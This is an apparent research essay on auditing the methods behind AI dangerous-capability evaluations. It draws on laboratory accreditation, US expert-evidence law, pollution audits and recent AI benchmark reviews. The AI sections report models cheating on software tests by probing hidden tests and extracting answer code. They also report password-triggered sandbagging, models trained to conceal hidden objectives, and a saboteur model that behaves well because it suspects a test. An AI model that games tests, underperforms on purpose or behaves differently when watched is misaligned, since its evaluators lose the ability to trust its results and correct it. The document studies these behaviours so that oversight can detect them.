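Laboratory accreditation comes closer to a pure method audit than accounting does. ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for laboratories that test materials or calibrate instruments. To be accredited, a laboratory must show outside assessors that its staff are competent, its equipment is accurate, its methods suit their purpose, and it knows how uncertain its measurements are. The assessors read records and watch staff carry out tests. They accredit the laboratory for particular kinds of test, such as measuring lead in drinking water, but don't recheck every result it has sent to customers.

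But the standard also requires laboratories to compare their performance with other laboratories' wherever a suitable comparison exists. They usually do this through proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends portions of the same material to many laboratories and compares each laboratory's measurement with an assigned value. The best assigned values come from knowing how the sample was made or from a very accurate reference measurement. Some schemes use the participants' consensus, which is less reliable because most participants could be making the same mistake.

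Organisers commonly express the outcome as a z-score, which is the difference between the laboratory's answer and the assigned value, divided by a standard deviation chosen for the scheme. If a water sample contains 10 micrograms of lead per litre and the standard deviation is 0.5, a laboratory that reports 11.6 has a z-score of (11.6 − 10) / 0.5, or 3.2. Schemes generally treat scores between −2 and 2 as satisfactory and scores above 3 or below −3 as a signal to act, so this laboratory would have to find out what went wrong.

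A laboratory can pass an assessment and still produce wrong results. Assessors visit briefly and look for the faults they can think of, so they can miss a contaminated chemical or a spreadsheet error that changes the measured value. Proficiency testing can catch such errors, but it covers only a few samples and doesn't show why an answer is wrong. An assessor can trace the fault and judge whether it could also affect other tests, so accreditation needs both assessments and proficiency testing.

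A known-answer test for an AI evaluation serves the same purpose as a proficiency sample in a laboratory. Laboratory staff who recognise a proficiency sample may give it to their best analyst or measure it five times. US rules therefore require medical laboratories to test proficiency samples the same way as patients' samples, and forbid sending proficiency samples to another laboratory for analysis. Similar rules for planted models would have to ban evaluators from spending extra days prompting them.

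ISO/IEC 17025 would also have required the developer to settle whether the virology score alone or its whole uncertainty interval had to fall below 50. Under the standard, a laboratory that declares that something passes or fails a specification must document its decision rule, which describes how the laboratory accounts for measurement uncertainty. The standard doesn't specify which rule is right for biological weapons, but having to choose one before seeing the score would prevent a developer from basing the choice on the result.

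Test cases with known answers are much harder to come by in AI. A chemist can add a weighed amount of lead to pure water, and everyone will agree on the concentration. A developer can train a model on virology and be fairly sure that it has improved, but would still need the evaluation to find out whether the model now gives beginners "significant" help. Testing a procedure on models with deliberately added abilities can show whether it detects those abilities, but gives less assurance about abilities that arise in ordinary training or that nobody knows how to add.

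Laboratory testing is also more repetitive than AI evaluation. Thousands of laboratories measure lead, many by similar methods, and one water sample is much like the next, so a laboratory that did well on last month's proficiency sample will probably do well on today's water. A new AI model may differ from its predecessor in ways that matter to the test, so an evaluation procedure's good performance on old known-answer cases is a less certain guide to how well it will work on the new model.

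### Courts and the gap between data and opinion

American judges have argued about whether anyone can check a method without checking the conclusion. A trial judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert witness. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court dropped an older test, which asked whether a technique was generally accepted, and told federal judges to ensure that scientific testimony is relevant and reliable. Among other things, they could ask whether anyone had tested the expert's technique and how often it gave wrong answers. The Court said their focus should be "solely on principles and methodology", not on the conclusions. The judge would act rather like a method auditor, leaving the jury to decide whether the expert was right.

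The Supreme Court had to apply this distinction four years later in *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997). Robert Joiner, an electrician in Georgia, often put his hands into the fluid that cooled his city's transformers. Some of the fluid contained PCBs, hazardous chemicals whose production Congress had largely banned. Joiner developed lung cancer and sued the manufacturers. He had smoked for about eight years, but his experts said that PCBs had probably contributed to the disease. They relied on mouse experiments and on studies of people exposed to PCBs or similar fluids.

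The trial judge refused to admit the testimony. An appeals court disagreed, partly because the judge had rejected the experts' conclusions, which the court thought the jury should assess. The Supreme Court then sided with the trial judge. The experimenters had injected infant mice with massive doses of concentrated PCBs, and the mice had developed a different kind of cancer. The studies of people also offered little support. One stopped short of blaming PCBs for the deaths it counted, another found an increase that was not statistically significant, a third didn't mention PCBs, and the people in the fourth had also eaten toxic rice oil.

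The Supreme Court held in Joiner's case that "conclusions and methodology are not entirely distinct from one another", and that a judge may exclude an expert's opinion if there is too great an analytical gap between it and the data. Joiner's lawyers had argued as if the only issue was whether an expert may ever rely on animal studies. The Court replied that the issue was whether the studies in this case supported the experts' opinions.

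An AI evaluation can have the same gap if a developer scores a model on questions about harmless viruses and then claims that it gives beginners no significant help with a weapon. An auditor who checks whether the data can support that kind of conclusion is still examining the method, but needs to know what the developer concluded as well as the protocol.

Justice John Paul Stevens disagreed with this part of the decision. He thought methodology and conclusions were as categorically different as means and ends. Joiner's experts had weighed all the evidence together, as the Environmental Protection Agency does when it assesses risks, and had never claimed that any single study was enough. The trial judge had examined the studies one at a time and found each inadequate. Stevens asked why a court should exclude the opinions of qualified experts who had used an acceptable method.

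His objection is a useful warning to auditors. The invented developer based its verdict on a test score and a small trial with forty beginners, neither of which would be convincing alone. An auditor who demanded that each piece of evidence prove the model safe would reject almost any verdict, including correct ones. But "we weighed all the evidence" is so loose a description of a method that it could justify nearly any conclusion. The majority's approach seems better for AI tests, as long as the auditor considers the evidence as a whole and asks the developer to explain why it justifies a pass.

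How much *Joiner* changed is open to dispute. Michael Gottesman, who argued the case for Joiner, later wrote that it gave judges broad discretion to assess the reliability of both an expert's methodology and conclusions. The decision itself was more limited, because the justices asked only whether the trial judge had abused her discretion, a lenient standard. Stevens pointed out that they had not said that admitting the testimony would have been wrong. A judge can find that mouse studies don't support an expert's opinion about Joiner's cancer without deciding what caused it.

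Congress's rules of evidence have since moved towards *Joiner*. According to a lawyers' commentary on JD Supra, amendments to Federal Rule of Evidence 702 in 2000 incorporated the idea that judges should examine an expert's factual basis and reasoning, but some courts continued to overlook gaps in the reasoning and to quote *Daubert* in support. Since a further amendment took effect in December 2023, the party that calls an expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements. The rule previously required that the expert had reliably applied the method to the facts. It now requires that the expert's opinion reflect a reliable application, which directs attention to what the expert claims.

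Under a similar rule for AI audits, the developer would have to show that its evidence supports the verdict, and the auditor wouldn't have to prove it wrong.

*Daubert* could limit judges to reviewing an expert's method, not the conclusions, because the opposing side can cross-examine the expert and call experts of its own, and then a jury decides. But an AI developer's verdict may face no such challenge before the model is released. If the auditor checks only the method, perhaps nobody outside the company will check the conclusion.

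### What changed when Gujarat's auditors stopped working for the plants

None of these arrangements helps much if the auditor would rather not find a problem. Gujarat's pollution audits had strong formal safeguards. Each audit team needed four qualified members and could audit at most fifteen plants a year. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. Yet the plants chose and paid their auditors, who reported far fewer violations than there were.

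Duflo and colleagues found that many plants paid less for an audit than a proper one would cost. Plants under the existing system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors probably skipped some of the readings. A reviewer who checked only the teams' qualifications and the rotation of firms would have missed this.

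The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a reformed system and left 240 in the existing one. In the reformed system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Technical staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the researchers paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

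Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at some plants in the existing system, where auditors weren't expecting them. About 56 per cent of these readings were within the legal limit, but the auditors had reported about 85 per cent. In the reformed system, about 62 per cent of repeat readings were within the limit, and the auditors had reported about 67 per cent. The gap was therefore about 5 percentage points in the reformed system, compared with 29 in the existing one.

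Some auditing firms worked in both systems during the same year and reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied, so better auditors joining the reformed system doesn't explain the result. Under the reformed system, pollution fell mostly at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because the worst polluters improved a great deal but still exceeded the limit.

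The effect can't be attributed to the repeat measurements alone, because the researchers introduced the changes as a package and had too few plants to test each one separately. They also argue that the changes depended on one another. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have remained valuable, and the risk of a repeat measurement might not have outweighed it. With higher pay but no checks, auditors could have taken the money and still accepted bribes. If auditors had been randomly assigned but paid the old price, their fee would not have covered the cost of measuring.

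Two comparisons offer some clues about the separate effects. Reported pollution in the reformed system jumped at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy. Firms in the existing system also became more accurate after a repeat measurement at one of their plants. Neither comparison was randomised, and the researchers describe the second as tentative.

For AI, the nearest equivalent to a Gujarat auditor is an outside evaluator whom the developer selects and pays. An evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient about a protocol as well as a score. Auditing only the method doesn't remove this conflict of interest, and it may make leniency harder to detect. A second team can check a chimney reading by measuring again, but two reviewers can honestly disagree about whether ten days of prompting is enough.

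Repeat measurement is easier with AI models in one way, since a stored copy doesn't change from week to week as a factory's emissions do. Random assignment would be harder, because Gujarat had 42 audit firms at work in the first year of the experiment and there are probably far fewer organisations that can competently test whether a model helps with biological weapons. A central fund could still pay them, and somebody other than the developer could choose which one does each audit. Without such changes, having another team re-mark a fifth of the virology answers might accomplish little, because the first team would still depend on the developer for its next job.

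## How far results move when the written method stays the same

Two teams can follow the same written protocol and report different scores, because no protocol settles every choice its users will face. In 2025 and 2026 researchers measured how much several of these choices affect scores. An auditor could have found some of the problems by reading the protocol, but others were visible only in the records of single runs, which show the model's actions, reasoning and marks in one attempt at one task.

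### Three ways to count a run in which the model cheated

METR tests AI models on software tasks and summarises each model's performance as a time horizon. The 50 per cent time horizon is the time a person would need for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time, according to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

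In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put code in its trial submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests used to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

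METR calculated the time horizon under three rules for these runs:

| How METR counted runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the tester excludes those runs (three out of six), and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. METR defines a model's horizon as the task length at which its success rate is 50 per cent, so the choice of rule determines whether tasks of this length lie beyond the horizon or within it.

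A few runs can have a large effect because the test has so few long tasks. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain an upper limit of 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

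METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

Without access to individual runs, an auditor would probably have missed this problem. The standard rule is clear and sensible on paper, and an auditor couldn't tell from reading it that another rule would raise the estimate more than twentyfold. With the runs, the auditor can see how often the model cheated and check whether the testers caught it. METR also thinks that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so two teams applying the same rule might still get different horizons.

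For a test of dangerous capabilities, counting cheating as failure is the least cautious of the three rules, because a model that cheats might also have been able to work out the answer itself. An auditor who sees only the protocol could at least ask the developer to report the score under every reasonable rule. METR reported scores this way without running any new tests.

### Faulty questions that experts had already checked

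SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, each based on a real issue reported in an open-source Python project. The model sees the report and the code and has to write a fix, which counts only if it passes all of the tests hidden from the model. OpenAI tracks progress in this kind of work as part of its frontier AI framework. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and filtering out the faulty ones. An auditor reading a description of this process would probably have approved it.

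OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company rechecked 138 problems its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team verified any fault they flagged. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4 per cent).

In 35.5 per cent of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one set of tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a working fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. In one case, a programmer had fixed three bugs together and the tests covered all three, but the model's description covered only one. Another 5.1 per cent had miscellaneous faults.

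OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, so the rate for the full set is probably lower than 59.4 per cent. But 82 problems are already 16 per cent of the 500. A model that solved all the others and none of these 82 would score about 84 per cent, and the best score at the time was 80.9 per cent.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training, which raised their scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that staff considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. Because faulty tests lower a score and memorised answers raise it, a total of 80 per cent could look reasonable while containing both errors.

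OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that a later OpenAI audit found serious faults in about 30 per cent of the new benchmark's 731 public tasks.

FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, also contained many faulty problems. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its 350 problems, some of which would take a researcher days. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, and that Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid. A full human review followed, and in June the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* listed 135 problems as corrected and 12 as removed, together 42 per cent of the benchmark.

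According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), all the models' scores rose after the corrections, but their ranking stayed similar. The faulty version would therefore have worked almost as well for finding the best model at mathematics, but such errors could matter much more to a developer with a fixed cutoff. In the virology test, if the answer key was wrong on 20 questions and the model had answered ten of those correctly, correcting the key would raise its score from 92 to 102 out of 200. That is just over the cutoff, so the model should have failed.

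An auditor could in principle find faults like these without seeing any runs, by reading the questions, the answer keys and the marking software. A description of the procedure would not be enough, since both benchmarks had gone through expert review. Even reading the questions might not reveal the faults, because three experts per problem had missed those in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had more success finding them after it used runs to identify the problems a capable model kept failing and put twice as many reviewers on each.

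### Runs that stop too early

The invented developer had to decide what to do when its search tool stopped responding. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes how Epoch handled several real cases of this kind. When Epoch tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 48 of its hardest problems, three attempts kept failing because of connection errors. Epoch retried each at least ten times and then marked them wrong.

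xAI's Grok 4 had connection errors on 8 of the 48 problems. Epoch was short of time and sent those attempts straight to scoring, where they generally counted as wrong. Grok 4's reported score was 2 per cent, equivalent to one correct answer, so the lost attempts could have made a large relative difference.

Epoch also limits how much text each model can process while working on a problem. It raised the limit tenfold in November 2025, after noticing that models were increasingly reaching it. Before that, some wrong answers may have reflected the limit rather than the model's mathematical ability.

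Epoch published all of this, which is more than many testers do. An auditor with only the written rules would know that failed connections count as wrong and that there is a limit on text, but not that the first rule affected a sixth of Grok 4's problems or that models kept reaching the limit. A count of failed and cut-off attempts would reveal both, even if the developer didn't share the attempts themselves.

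### When two documented set-ups give different scores

Testers can also get very different scores by openly changing the method. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and goals by playing. Software called a harness shows the model each position and carries out its moves.

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its own benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The score was 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

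Those were each harness's best scores, and they came from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. At the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7 and 98.6 per cent. With reasoning effort set to "none", the model still scored 96.7 per cent on the Provider Adapter, so the harness mattered more than the reasoning setting.

This gap comes from using two methods, whereas the scoring and question faults arose within one. ARC Prize documents both harnesses, labels each score and explains that it uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. An auditor could learn from the documents alone that the scores aren't interchangeable, and could check that a developer had used the one that suited its claim. For a dangerous-capability test, the suitable score will usually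 be the one from the stronger set-up if criminals could get hold of that set-up.

The auditor could not have learned the size of the gap from the documents. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how staff investigated an earlier model's poor performance. They looked at individual attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol and noticed that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves as the history grew longer. When staff changed both settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

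OpenAI had good reason to investigate because it thought the low score understated its model's ability. A developer whose model gets a low score on a test of biological weapons capability has much less reason to look for a fault in the harness. Auditors should therefore examine the set-up most closely when the result is the one the developer wanted.

Labels also help only if people read them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7 per cent on that same harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake.

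### Looking for flaws that researchers planted

Researchers have run several tests of methods for auditing AI models, using cases where the answer is already known. In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw or a secret objective in a model, and another team has to find it without being told what it is.

Anthropic published an early example in March 2025. Its researchers gave a model the objective of exploiting faults in the system that rewarded it during training, then trained it to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective.

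People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic therefore had AI agents replay it. A single agent succeeded 13 per cent of the time, while a system that ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings succeeded 42 per cent of the time. A search tool for the model's training data and interpretability tools, which examine the model's internal workings, were key to winning. An outsider who could only chat with the model would have neither. Anthropic cautions that it developed the agents on the same game it used to test them, so the success rates may not carry over to other cases.

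The game closest to a dangerous-capability test concerned sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team trained five models. Two performed worse than they could on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

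A blue team then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. The team read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes, which check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. It classified one model out of five correctly, fewer than coin tosses would get on average. It missed one sandbagger and accused all three honest models. Given another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right.

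But the training was more useful than that score suggests. Training on a single correct example of how to answer a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. Some honest models improved too, which is why the blue team couldn't tell which models had been sandbagging. A developer testing for dangerous capabilities doesn't need to know whether a model was sandbagging, as long as the test measures the model at its best.

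An auditor who read a protocol calling for 160 hours of careful prompting and transcript review might well think it thorough. The auditor could show that it wasn't by planting a sandbagging model, without seeing any runs of the model the developer wanted to release. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that their exercise, with one blue team and ten models including those from a practice game, is too small to give an error rate. They also warn that full performance may be easier to restore in models trained to respond to a password than in models that sandbag without being trained to.

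AuditBench is much larger, with 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 kinds of behaviour, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests, and combined two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses, any one of which could count as a success.

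The agent found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58 per cent with the best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue. That tool didn't require access to the target's internal workings. Tools that did require it helped with some models but never matched the best of the others, so more access doesn't automatically make an auditor more successful. But permission to train the models helped in the sandbagging game, and searching the training data, which wasn't among the tools in AuditBench, helped in the replay of Anthropic's game.

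Success also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2 per cent on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. An auditor who planted only the first kind would conclude that the procedure missed about half of all cases, even though it missed more than three-quarters of the second kind. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that nobody knows which kind better resembles future models, so they recommend testing on many kinds.

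### Automated graders and lost evidence

Developers often use AI models to grade test transcripts because there are too many for people to read. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless ones. The saboteurs made no special effort to avoid detection. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, along with scores and a summary report for each model. A human researcher who didn't know which models were saboteurs then had two hours to classify all five, and did so correctly.

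The automated agent would have caught only one of the three saboteurs without the researcher. Its grades for individual transcripts were almost always correct, and both saboteurs it missed had transcripts with clear evidence of sabotage. But all five models behaved erratically at times, and the agent lost this evidence when it averaged the scores and wrote its summary. The researcher found it by reading the worst-scoring transcripts. Treutlein and colleagues note that the averages would have been enough if the harmless models had behaved as well as the models Anthropic sells.

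An auditor who knew only that a grader agreed with experts on individual transcripts would have approved this procedure. Average scores alone would have led an auditor to clear two saboteurs. To find the problem, an auditor would need to read the most worrying transcripts as well as a random sample.

Graders can also raise false alarms. When the researchers asked a model to look for subtle flaws that might indicate sabotage, it found some in the work of the harmless models too. It never flagged the harmless models when asked to look only for clear signs. The wording of a grader's instructions can therefore also change a result, so an auditor should compare the grader's marks with experts' marks again whenever the developer changes the wording or the grading model.

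### When the model knows it is being tested

A known-answer test also relies on the model behaving in the test as it would elsewhere. In one of Treutlein and colleagues' transcripts, an employee pressed a saboteur to release another AI model without permission. In its private reasoning, the saboteur referred to its hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and considered whether the request was a test. It reasoned that refusing in a test might build trust and give it more freedom to cause damage later. It then checked the employee's claimed authority, found that it didn't exist, and refused. A grader who saw only the final answer would have marked it as good behaviour.

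METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. METR could see this because OpenAI had given METR access to the model's raw reasoning. Neither a written protocol nor a table of scores would show this behavior.

Even full transcripts may not be enough if a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks an ordinary evaluation before release can't determine whether such models have improved or are hiding their misbehaviour, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

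## The access and records that a method audit needs

Broken tools, discarded runs and badly marked answers seldom appear in the documents developers publish. An outsider auditing a test method therefore needs some internal records, and the developer will want to know which ones and why.

### What published reports leave out

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 earlier works on AI evaluation and identifies six kinds of context a reader needs to interpret a result: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, the integrity of the process (including who chose and paid the auditors), and whether anybody reviewed the work.

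They then looked for this context in 20 reports on leading AI models, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside evaluators. They scored each report on each kind of information, giving 0 for none, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for the integrity of the process. Only seven reports gave any details about access or resources, and only three gave any about the integrity of the process. Even those three mostly described arrangements with the people who provided human scores for comparison. None of the 20 reports specified what would make its findings out of date.

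The scale is coarse and measures only how thorough a report is, so a report that admitted nobody had reviewed it, and explained why, would get full marks for review. But the gap in reporting on access matters for a method audit, because a low score means little if the reader doesn't know whether the testers had two days or two months.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, looked more closely at three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared each chemical or biological test with the criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Some of its 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic marking, so at most 23 apply to any one test. Sixteen of the 23 were each met in part or in full by at least one report, but no report met the other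 seven. None gave an example question or full details of elicitation, and none stated what evidence would have shown its conclusions to be wrong.

These were among the most detailed reports available at the time, but even small omissions could mislead. OpenAI's report included a virology troubleshooting test on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. OpenAI disclosed the format it used, but a reader who didn't know how much the format mattered would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

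A much larger survey, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), suggests that reporting remains poor. It draws on about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the data lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length. Among 180 cases that both a developer and an outsider had reported, outsiders supplied 16.6 per cent of the basic settings on average and developers supplied none. No benchmark's record linked to a preregistered plan. The survey mostly covers ordinary benchmarks, and because Reuel and colleagues gathered much of the data automatically, they may have missed details that a developer published elsewhere.

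Publishing more doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal addressed to a leading machine-learning conference, discusses the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside organisations published evaluations. But key sections of the risk report were missing from the public version, and outsiders could not reproduce the safety claims.

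### What a log has to contain

A run log lists every run, but an auditor also needs to see what happened during some of them. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the record of a run into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the model received before it started, including the task, the tools and any standing instructions. The execution is the sequence of steps it took, including its reasoning, tool use and any error messages. The outputs are its final answer and the grading, which should include the rubric and the grader's decision. Collecting the inputs can be hard because some instructions come from the benchmark, some from the software around the model and some from the company that provides the model.

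Kirgis and colleagues tried this on a test in which AI models act as customer service agents for an airline. They looked for tasks that almost every model failed, or that the more capable models failed relatively often, since both patterns suggest a fault in the task. AI judges then read the logs without seeing the marks and decided whether each answer deserved to pass, and the researchers checked every question by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. Removing them raised the average share of tasks that a model got right in all five attempts from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent across 13 models.

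For a customer service agent, an error like this means the model is better than its score. If a test for dangerous capabilities has the same kind of error, a developer may release a model that it should have held back. Kirgis and colleagues list common causes of scores that are too low, including missing tools, overly strict grading and refusals counted as failures. In some benchmarks, tool-use errors accounted for at least half of the failed tasks. An auditor who has only the final scores can't tell whether a model lacked the skill or its tools didn't work.

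### Four levels of access

Brundage and colleagues call their four degrees of confidence AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and describe what auditors would see at each.

At AAL-1, an audit takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditors send questions to several versions of the model, read its reasoning and turn its safety filters on and off. The company gives them an overview of its safeguards and written statements about its practices, and they interview a few key staff. They can find dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. But they take the company's statements largely at face value and can't tell whether staff follow the documented practices.

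An AAL-2 audit takes months. The auditors see samples of the testing logs, records of how the company made its decisions, and its full argument that a system is safe. They interview staff in several departments, repeat some of the company's evaluations, and check that the model they are examining is the one the company has deployed. They can detect sloppiness, selective reporting of favourable results, and differences between policy and practice in the areas they examine. They still have to assume that those areas are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

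An AAL-3 audit lasts for years. The auditors have full access to the models, may examine any process or decision, and can read internal messages about safety as staff write them. This should expose most concealment, including major training runs that the company hasn't disclosed. The auditors still depend on their monitoring systems working as intended, and readers have to trust that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

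Brundage and colleagues intend AAL-4 to be strong enough to verify a treaty between states. Several independent teams would use logs that reveal any tampering, check the computer hardware and make unannounced inspections. Even then, somebody might invent a new way to cheat or find a flaw in a trusted encryption method.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. AAL-1 would not be enough for a method audit, because an auditor at that level can read a protocol and criticise its design but can't confirm that staff followed it.

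A method audit therefore needs AAL-2 access, but only to the records of the teams that test models and judge the results. It doesn't require months of interviews across the company. It does need a complete list of test runs, which AAL-2 doesn't provide, because a sample of the testing logs can't establish how many times staff ran a test.

### Records the developer could keep anyway

Many of these records would be useful to the developer even if no outsider asked for them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI companies could set up such a function, which checks a company's own controls and reports to its board. Most large listed companies and financial firms already have one.

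Gomez and colleagues sort information into four types taken from Homewood and colleagues. Structural information, such as organisation charts and safety policies, shows how the company intends to work. Procedural information describes how staff should put those policies into practice, and includes evaluation methods. Operational information comes from interviews, walkthroughs and incident records. Technical information includes evaluation results, system logs and the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

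An auditor can use procedural documents alone to judge whether a method is well designed, but needs operational information to find out whether staff follow it. Gomez and colleagues cite Boeing's 737 MAX, where audits found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures.

They also suggest that auditors read the minutes of the board and risk committee to see whether the company released a model while someone's safety concerns were unresolved. Auditors can also ask for a documented occasion on which the safety framework stopped or changed a decision. If there has never been one, every model may have been harmless, or the framework may have no influence. To confirm that the company deployed the same model it tested, auditors can compare cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a file that change if anyone alters the file.

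Companies also have to keep the records long enough. Gomez and colleagues give a hypothetical audit finding in which a company's routine data deletion removed the details of a security incident before anyone could investigate. The same could happen to the transcripts of a dangerous-capability test if the developer treats them as temporary files. The developer should keep them at least until an auditor has finished with them, and preferably for as long as people can use the model.

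Brundage and colleagues are right that internal auditors aren't independent enough to provide credible assurance on their own, so an internal auditor's approval can't replace an outside audit. But internal auditors can make an outside audit cheaper by making sure the records exist.

### Matching the records to the questions

No published checklist covers everything that a method audit needs. STREAM includes most of the design, elicitation and scoring details, Kirgis and colleagues cover transcripts, and Gomez and colleagues cover decisions and changes. Together with a full list of runs and exclusions, these come to ten records:

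| Audit question | Record | How much the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did staff settle the test before seeing results? | Test plan dated before the first run, with the cutoff and the rules for discarding runs | Complete, with hazardous questions available on site |
| Did staff test the right model? | Version identifiers for the tested and released models, and an account of any differences | Complete, but without the weights |
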